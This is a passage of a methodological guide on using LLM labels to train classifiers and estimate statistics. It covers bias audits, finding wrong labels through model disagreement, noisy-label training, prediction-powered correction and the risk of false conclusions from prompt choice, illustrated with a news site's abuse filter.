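Even without gold labels, low agreement between two prompts shows that their average accuracy is limited. If the prompts disagree on 20 percent of comments and each comment has one correct label, at least one prompt is wrong on every comment where they disagree. Their average error rate is therefore at least 10 percent.

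High agreement between prompts doesn't guarantee accurate labels, because all the prompts go to the same annotator. If it has learned to associate a dialect with abuse, it may flag harmless comments in that dialect under every wording and still get a high stability score. Stability shows that a result doesn't depend on one particular phrasing, but gold labels are still needed to check whether the result is correct.

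### Audits by class and group

To audit the annotator's errors, the news site should calculate precision and recall for each label. It should also group the comments by features such as dialect, topic or length, and compare the share of harmless comments that the annotator flags in each group.

These comparisons need many more texts than a general gold sample supplies. Suppose the annotator flags 12 percent of harmless comments in one dialect and 6 percent in another. With 200 harmless comments from each, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is 5.6 points, so the site could only just detect it. The site therefore has to draw extra comments from any group it wants to audit. It also has to choose the groups in advance, because among 20 groups that the annotator treats equally, about one will show a significant difference by chance.

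Even a clear difference between groups may be due to topic or length, which the paired test described earlier rules out. Suppose the site swaps the party name in 200 comments, and 18 labels change to ABUSIVE while 4 change to NOT_ABUSIVE. The net increase in ABUSIVE labels is 14 in 200, or 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The site should also send the unedited comments a second time. If 20 labels change between identical requests, about equally in both directions, most of the 22 changes in the paired test may be random. In that case, only the imbalance between the two directions in the paired test is evidence of bias. As a second control, the site can make an edit that should have no effect, such as replacing one weekday with another. If changing the weekday alters as many labels as changing the party, the annotator is reacting to small edits in general.

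Pairs need no gold labels as long as people agree that the feature shouldn't matter, so testing a few hundred takes little work. However, they can reveal only biases that someone thought to test. Reading the annotator's errors in the gold sample is slower, but it can uncover kinds of errors that nobody expected.

An audit often leads to a new rule in the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* used one sample to find problems and decide what to revise, and a second to evaluate the revised codebook. It also tested whether a smaller first sample would have led to the same decisions. The news site could run a similar test by repeating its audit on random halves of its sample. If the halves reveal different problems, the sample is too small to guide a revision.

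### Finding wrong labels through disagreement

People can't check all 50,000 labels, but a second model can relabel every comment, and people can then read the comments where the two labels differ. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* to find errors in existing datasets that label whether a text, such as a summary, is consistent with its source.

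Researchers had four LLMs label 160 texts from each of four datasets with four zero-shot prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities. When the LLMs' combined answer differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers reread the text without seeing either answer.

| Type of text | LLMs disagreed with the label (% of texts) | Label was wrong (% of texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4 | 16.9 |
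| Dialogue | 34.4 | 21.2 |
| Fact verification | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Paraphrases | 22.5 | 6.2 |

In three of the four datasets, the original label was right in more than half of the disagreements, so replacing every disputed label with the LLMs' answer would have made those datasets less accurate. But when the LLMs gave their answer a probability above 95 percent, more than two thirds of the original labels they disputed were wrong. Adding models and prompts also improved error detection.

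A developer could apply the same method to a chatbot's labels, although Nahum and colleagues tested it on human labels. The second model should come from a different developer than the chatbot's, because related models are more likely to share errors. If the vendor doesn't reveal probabilities, a developer can estimate them by repeating the request and counting how often each answer appears.

The method's main weakness is that nobody rereads a text when the models agree with the original label, so the percentages in the table are minimums. The corrected labels also favor the LLMs, because every correction changes a label to the LLMs' combined answer, while errors they share with the original label still count as correct. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 percent with the corrected labels, but its true accuracy is probably below 83 percent.

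The news site can estimate how many errors the models share by checking a random sample of the labels they agree on. If two models agree on 47,000 comments and 2 percent of those labels are wrong, comparing the models' labels would miss 940 errors. *AURA-Eval* sampled scenarios for its human check from those on which the LLM judges were unanimous as well as those on which they disagreed.

#### Errors and ambiguous texts

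Disagreement can also mean that a text has no clear answer. Nakamura and colleagues measured it across 13 models with the formula

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p),

where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is the probability that two answers drawn at random differ, and its maximum is 0.5. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed best, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three coders agreed and 0.250 on texts that divided them. The other seven studies gave almost the same figures.

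Some texts in Nahum and colleagues' study were probably ambiguous too, which would make some of the "wrong" labels debatable. The two researchers who reread the disputed texts agreed on only 76 percent of them at first, and on 93 percent after discussion.

The pattern of disagreement can help separate the two cases. If several models confidently give the same answer and the stored label differs, the label is probably wrong, unless the models share a bias. If the models disagree with one another, the codebook may lack a rule, and a person should read the comment before anyone changes its label. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first having people code a small random sample by hand, then reading texts on which the models disagree. They would exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its disagreements may only reflect its poor performance.

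Running one model repeatedly is a cheaper way to find ambiguous texts, but it is unreliable. In the ten-run test described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 41 percent of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11 percent of the others. For the more stable Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2 and 1 percent, too close to show which texts were ambiguous.

### Testing the student

As in the reclaimed-word example, testing the student against the annotator's labels measures only how well the student copies them. Suppose the annotator is wrong on 7 percent of comments and the student disagrees with it on 3 percent, and so scores 97 percent against its labels. With two possible labels, the student's true error rate could be from 4 percent, if every disagreement corrects a mistake, to 10 percent, if every disagreement adds one.

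Nahum and colleagues' data show a similar effect with human labels. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on other texts from the same four datasets. Against the original test labels, it was 76 percent accurate and ranked second among nine models on a related score. Against the corrected labels, it was 73 percent accurate and ranked eighth. It had probably learned some of the original annotators' habits, which raised its score on the original test labels. The corrections also favor LLMs, which may explain part of the drop in rank. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* avoided the problem by training a model on LLM labels and testing it on human ones, although a single person provided the human labels.

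A gold test set alone doesn't show whether the student's errors come from its labels or from the difficulty of the task. To find out, the news site needs to compare it with a student trained on gold labels. If the site can afford 1,000 gold labels beyond its test set, it should train one student on those and another, with the same settings, on the chatbot's labels for the same 1,000 comments. Any consistent difference between the two then comes from the labels. A third student, trained on all the chatbot's labels, shows whether quantity makes up for lower quality.

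The site should compare the student models' precision and recall on abusive comments as well as their accuracy. Lu and Smith's tweet classifier lost much more macro-F1 than accuracy when trained on a chatbot's labels. The test set therefore needs extra abusive comments, and any overall figure should be weighted to correct for them.

One training run per student is not enough, given how much Lu and Smith's students varied between runs. Five runs of each would show whether the students differ by more than the usual variation between runs. The site should also count the comments on which the five versions disagree.

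Finally, the site can run its edited pairs through both the annotator and the student. If swapping the party name changes the annotator's share of ABUSIVE labels by 7 points and the student's by 12, training has probably amplified the bias. A change of only 2 points in the student's share would suggest that it mostly did not learn the bias. The pairs should also test some features that the annotator ignored, because the student can learn shortcuts that the annotator doesn't use. If most of the abusive comments in the training file were in capital letters, the student might flag a polite comment just for being in capitals, even though the annotator had labeled every comment in the file correctly.

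## Reducing and correcting the errors

How to handle labeling errors depends on what the labels are for. The news site needs a filter that judges each comment correctly. A social scientist with the same 50,000 comments may only want to know what share of them is abusive, and can estimate that share accurately even if thousands of the labels are wrong.

| Aim | Methods | What they require |
|---|---|---|
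| Better labels | A more detailed codebook, voting, human review of doubtful texts | Extra requests or human labels |
| A student less harmed by bad labels | Changes to the training texts, the target labels or the training procedure | Control over training |
| A correct statistic | A correction based on a random gold sample | At least a hundred or so human labels |

Adding the missing rules to the codebook is still the first remedy to try, because it costs little and makes every later step easier.

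### Voting over prompts or models

A majority vote over several prompts or models, like the one Horych and colleagues used, reduces random errors but not shared ones. The annotator that marked all 400 harmless uses of a reclaimed word as abusive also made random errors on 3 percent of the other 9,600 comments. If the site uses three prompts that each make these errors at the same rates, and their random errors are independent, the vote is wrong on one of the other comments only when at least two prompts are wrong, which happens about 0.26 percent of the time. The random errors fall from 288 to about 25, and the accuracy of the labels rises from 93.1 to 95.7 percent. All 400 errors on the reclaimed word remain, because the three prompts agree on them. The student may gain very little from the vote, since it would have averaged out most of the random errors anyway.

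Real votes usually do worse than this because the errors are rarely independent. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared single few-shot answers with a vote over several sampled answers on six classification tasks. The vote never improved accuracy on the training texts by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

Using different models should help more, but their errors are often highly correlated, according to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that three LLMs tended to confuse the same categories in a nine-category task. Törnberg's 19 models had much the same dialect bias, so a panel of them would probably still flag harmless comments in African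 American English.

### Sending doubtful comments to people

A split vote can also show which comments a person should read. Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing labels for replacement, using their 7-billion-parameter Qwen annotator. One ranked the texts by the entropy of the annotator's probabilities,

H = −sum over all labels y of p(y) × log p(y),

which is highest when all labels are equally probable. They replaced the labels with the highest entropy, trying the top 5 and the top 25 percent. For the other repair, they prompted the annotator several times with different worked examples and replaced every label that flipped. The replacements were human labels in both cases.

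| Task (student's accuracy, percent) | No repair | High-entropy labels replaced | Flipped labels replaced | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Products | 92.7 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Manifestos | 71.5 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Tweets | 83.9 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

Replacing high-entropy labels helped little. Accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, although macro-F1 on the tweets rose from 56.5 to 61.4 percent. The annotator may have assigned many wrong labels with high confidence, in which case ranking by uncertainty would miss them. Replacing flipped labels worked much better. On the manifestos, it raised macro-F1 from 60.6 to 78.0 percent, close to the 79.4 percent for gold labels.

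These results don't fully match the paper's summary. Lu and Smith write in their introduction that the repairs recovered 60 to 75 percent of the gap to gold labels and that neither made the student models more stable. In the table, replacing flipped labels recovered between 57 and 84 percent of the accuracy gap, while replacing high-entropy labels widened the gap on three tasks. Replacing flipped labels also raised Krippendorff's alpha among the five training runs on the manifestos from 0.44 to 0.83, almost the same as with gold labels. Alpha fell only on the tweets, from 0.68 to 0.61.

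Part of the improvement must come from having more human labels in the training set. A fairer test would compare relabeling the flipped comments with relabeling the same number chosen at random. Human labels are also the main expense. If 3,000 of the site's comments flipped, relabeling them would cost about $560 at the rate Pangakis and Wolken estimated for trained assistants, while five rounds of chatbot labels would cost about $40.

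Comments with the reclaimed word would not flip, so this method would never send them to a person. But once an audit has found the error, the site can search for the word and have people label all 400 harmless uses along with any abusive ones. That would remove more than half of the annotator's 688 errors, including all the ones the student would learn. Systematic errors are easier to collect and fix than random ones once someone knows what they have in common. A dialect is harder to search for than a word, so the site might need a separate classifier to find comments written in one.

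### Training a student on doubtful labels

A developer who can't replace the labels can change how the student learns from them. Xia and colleagues instead changed the annotator's output by telling it to list every plausible label rather than choose one. On three datasets, lists from GPT-3.5, which newer models have replaced, included the correct label 14 to 27 percentage points more often than single answers did.

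The student first treats all the listed labels as equally likely. As training proceeds, its own predictions shift the target toward one of them:

target for label j = p(j) ÷ sum of p over the listed labels.

If the annotator lists "insult" and "threat" and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the new targets are 0.75 and 0.25. Xia and colleagues also drop texts for which the student's most probable label is outside the list, unless that label's probability becomes very high.

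Students trained this way averaged 81.0 percent accuracy on the test sets of the six tasks, compared with 78.4 percent for those trained on single labels and 88.5 percent for those trained on gold labels. The method closed about a quarter of the gap between single and gold labels. It would do little for the news site's current filter, because a list that contains both ABUSIVE and NOT_ABUSIVE provides no information. It suits tasks with many categories, where a list of two or three labels rules out the rest.

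Xia and colleagues also prove that a student can tolerate more labeling errors when it learns from the annotator's two most probable labels instead of one. The proof assumes that the correct label is more common than any single wrong label within each class. It also assumes that all texts in a class are equally similar to one another, so it doesn't cover errors that occur only in comments with a particular word.

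#### Discounting labels that look wrong

Other methods try to detect wrong labels during training. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before exceptions, so a label to which the network assigns a low probability early in training is more likely to be wrong. In co-teaching, a developer trains two networks at the same time and treats the examples with the smallest loss as correctly labeled.

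Ye and colleagues compared several such methods with their own, SiDyP, using BERT as the student. SiDyP first trains BERT on the annotator's labels and records how far each text lies from its assigned label in BERT's internal representation. It treats the most distant texts as probably mislabeled. It then takes candidate labels for each text from its nearest neighbors among the remaining texts, and trains a second model to convert the annotator's label into the most probable true one. The procedure needs an estimate of the error rate but no gold labels.

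The table gives results for zero-shot labels from the open-weight Llama 3 70B, which newer models have replaced.

| Task (percent correct) | Llama itself | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, co-teaching | BERT, SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial claims | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Question types | 81.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| Relations between words | 47.5 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 64.3 |
| News topics | 74.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

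The paper reports that SiDyP improved on ordinary training by an average of 7.21 points for zero-shot labels. Five of the eight comparisons in that average come from the word-relations task, which Ye and colleagues repeated with four other annotators, and the gains there were 8 to 13 points. On the other three tasks, the gains were 1.5 to 4.1 points, and on news topics the student still did worse than Llama. The method seems most useful when a large share of the labels is wrong, though a developer with labels that bad should probably look for a better prompt or annotator first.

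Both methods depend on a wrong label standing out from the labels of similar texts. The nearest neighbors of a comment with the reclaimed word would be other comments with the same word and the same wrong label, so the error wouldn't stand out. A correctly labeled example of a rare kind of abuse, however, might look like a mistake. Before using either method, the site should use gold labels to check that the method doesn't lower recall on rare classes.

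#### Three remedies for inherited bias

In their study of bias inheritance, Li and colleagues tried three ways to keep biased generated texts from affecting the model trained on them:

- They put a warning that the text might contain bias before each generated text. This resembles inoculation prompting.
- They masked words that identify a group. A placeholder replaced gendered names and cultural labels, and "they" replaced "he" and "she".
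- They added a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the model's average internal representations of real and generated texts:

extra loss = (average for real texts − average for generated texts)².

The warning, masking and the extra loss term all reduced the harm to Llama 3.1's accuracy at identifying women's professions from their biographies. The warning worked best overall on this task, and masking helped least. The extra loss term worked best for recommending salaries and choosing whom to hire, though it was less reliable when half of the training data was generated.

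The remedies were weaker against cultural bias. None worked well when real and generated examples had the same questions but different answers. In stories about people from different cultures, the warning was sometimes even less effective than masking. With GPT-4o mini, where the bias had lowered men's salaries and hiring rates, Li and colleagues tested only the warning and masking. Masking raised men's salaries and hiring rates in almost every case, but did not close the gap between men and women.

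Masking is the easiest of the three to adapt to annotation. The news site could replace every party name with "[PARTY]" before sending comments to the chatbot, then restore the names in the training file. The name could no longer affect the label, although other words might still reveal the party. Masking would remove information that is sometimes necessary for labeling, for example when a party's name is part of a pun or an insult. It can't remove dialect, because dialect affects the grammar of the whole comment.

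### Correcting a statistic

A researcher who wants only a total or an average can correct it without finding the individual errors. Suppose the chatbot flags 13.5 percent of all 50,000 comments. People then label a random 1,000 and find that 10.0 percent are abusive, while the chatbot flagged 13.4 percent of the same 1,000. The correction adds the average difference between the gold and chatbot labels in the sample:

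corrected share = mean model label + mean of (gold − model)

= 13.5% + (10.0% − 13.4%) = 10.1%.

Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The paper proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid no matter how inaccurate the model is, as long as the gold sample represents the full collection and the model did not learn from it.

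For a share, the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (model − gold) ÷ n + variance of model labels ÷ N),

where n is the number of gold labels and N the number of texts with only model labels. N is usually so large that the second term hardly matters. Suppose the chatbot made 54 false alarms and missed 20 abusive comments in the gold sample. The corrected share then has a margin of about 1.7 points, while the human labels alone would give 10.0 percent with a margin of 1.9 points. All the chatbot's labels together add about as much precision as 200 more human labels would. With a better annotator that disagreed with people on only 20 of the 1,000 comments, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points.

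#### The correction for each text

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced a related method called design-based supervised learning. It calculates a corrected value for each text:

corrected value = Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ).

- Ŷ is the predicted label. It can be the chatbot's own label or the prediction of a model that uses the chatbot's label and other information about the text.
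- Y is the gold label, which exists only if a person has read the text.
- R is 1 if a person has read the text and 0 otherwise.
- π is the probability with which the researcher selected the text for human reading.

When a separate model supplies the predicted label Ŷ for a text, Egami and colleagues train that model on other gold-labeled texts.

In the example, π is 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.02, so each comment in the gold sample represents 50. Let 1 mean abusive and Ŷ be the chatbot's label. A false alarm in the gold sample then gets the value 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49, and a missed abusive comment there gets 0 + 50 × (1 − 0) = 51. Every other comment keeps the chatbot's label. The values add up to 6,750 − 54 × 50 + 20 × 50 = 5,050, which is again 10.1 percent of 50,000.

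This correction doesn't remove the errors from the training set. The 49,000 comments that nobody read still have the chatbot's labels, including the wrong ones. The corrected values are right only on average, so a classifier can't learn how to label a comment from a value of −49. Egami and colleagues say their method is not meant for projects that need to classify each document. The site can still put the human labels into the training file, as long as it keeps a separate gold set for testing.

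The selection probability can differ from text to text, so the same human labels can repair many doubtful labels and still give an unbiased estimate. Suppose labels flip on 3,000 of 50,000 comments. The site could have people read 600 of those, each with a weight of 5, and 400 of the other 47,000, each with a weight of 117.5. However, if the annotator had missed one abusive comment among the 400, that comment would raise the estimate by more than 0.2 points. Every comment must have some chance of selection, because if people read only the comments that flipped, the correction can't account for errors that the annotator makes consistently.

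#### Results with 100 gold labels

Egami and colleagues tested the correction on 17 datasets labeled by Flan-UL2, an older open-weight model. They estimated how common each category was, using 100 gold labels per dataset. The table gives the typical error of the estimate for three of the tasks.

| Task | Model's accuracy (%) | Error, model labels only (points) | Error, 100 gold labels only (points) | Error, corrected (points) |
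|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6 | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

On toxicity, the model was so inaccurate that its labels added almost nothing to the 100 gold labels. On emotion, the uncorrected estimate had the smallest error because the model's mistakes partly canceled out. But the confidence intervals from the uncorrected labels contained the true share of an emotion only 67 percent of the time instead of 95. A researcher without gold labels also can't know whether the mistakes cancel out.

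The guarantee also assumes that the researcher sets the size of the gold sample in advance. A researcher who keeps adding human labels until the result looks convincing will be wrong more often than the interval's stated error rate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* proposes intervals that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops.

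A correction based only on overall error rates can fail when the errors depend on a text's place in a conversation. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that LLM labels made online conversations appear to escalate after someone addressed another person as "you". Agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem, and correcting for measured error rates did not fix it. The paper recommends drawing the gold sample from every part of the pattern under study, which here includes replies with and without "you", and reporting the estimate from human labels.

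### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, and the comparison can be wrong even when the labels are quite accurate. *Benchmark Illusion* gives the example of a drug trial in which an LLM searches patients' records for side effects. The LLM's error rate has to be the same for patients who took the drug and those who did not. If it misses more side effects among those who took it, the drug will look safer than it is. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

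The largest test of this problem is a 2025 study of "LLM hacking", the researchers' term for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task, most of them zero-shot, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than others to describe content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the LLM's labels with the one from human labels.

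The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest about 50 percent. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best model, found a difference in 26 percent of cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show one, it missed the difference in 32 percent of cases and reversed its direction in 4 percent. Even when its conclusion was right, the effect size was off by 41 percent on average. Newer models have replaced all 18. The larger of the 18 did better, but some tasks had a high rate of wrong conclusions even with F1 scores above 0.93.

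#### How a paraphrase can change the result

The researchers also calculated which factors predicted a wrong conclusion. The choice between zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and between short and detailed ones, accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variance. Yet they say that a few paraphrases of a prompt are enough to make almost anything look statistically significant.

Both can be true, because a small change in the labels can move a result across the threshold for significance. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 comments about each of two parties, and the chatbot flags 120 about one and 150 about the other. The difference is significant, with a p-value just under 0.05. Paraphrasing the prompt then adds two flags to the first group and removes three from the second. This changes five of the 2,000 labels and moves accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point, but it raises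 the p-value to 0.10. A different paraphrase could push the result the other way, so the paraphrases would appear to have no effect when averaged over many hypotheses.

The figure of less than 1 percent also understates the role of prompts. The analysis counted accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt made the labels more accurate, the effect was attributed to accuracy and not to the prompt. All the factors together explained only 15 percent of the variance. The analysis also compared types of prompts, not individual wordings.

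The claim about paraphrases is also exaggerated. In 94 percent of the cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, but the combinations came from 18 models as well as the different prompts. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70 percent, which is still high enough for a dishonest researcher to get the result they want most of the time. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result can also report a false difference by accident.

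#### False positives and missed effects

The study also found that, without a statistical correction, analyses using LLM labels had false-positive rates of 30 to 38 percent when the rate should have been 5 percent, even if the researchers mixed in some human labels. A random sample of 100 human labels, analyzed alone, led to fewer false positives than thousands of uncorrected LLM labels, because a small random sample makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

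Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives. A related method, which sends people the texts that the LLM is most likely to get wrong, brought the rate down to about 5 percent with 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture of human and LLM labels, because valid confidence intervals are wider and make a real effect harder to establish.

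With 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any method that used an LLM. The comparison somewhat favors the human labels, because they came from the same set that defined the correct conclusion. The datasets averaged about 3,900 texts, so 1,000 labels were often a large part of that set. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the human labels contained fewer errors than they would for ordinary texts.

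A researcher who wants to announce a new effect should use a corrected estimate or human labels alone. Uncorrected LLM labels are more suitable for an early search, where missing an effect is worse than following up a false one. In either case, the researcher can guard against choosing a convenient result by fixing the models, prompts and statistical tests in advance and reporting every combination. A stricter option is to register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterward, so that the researcher cannot adjust the prompts to suit that model.
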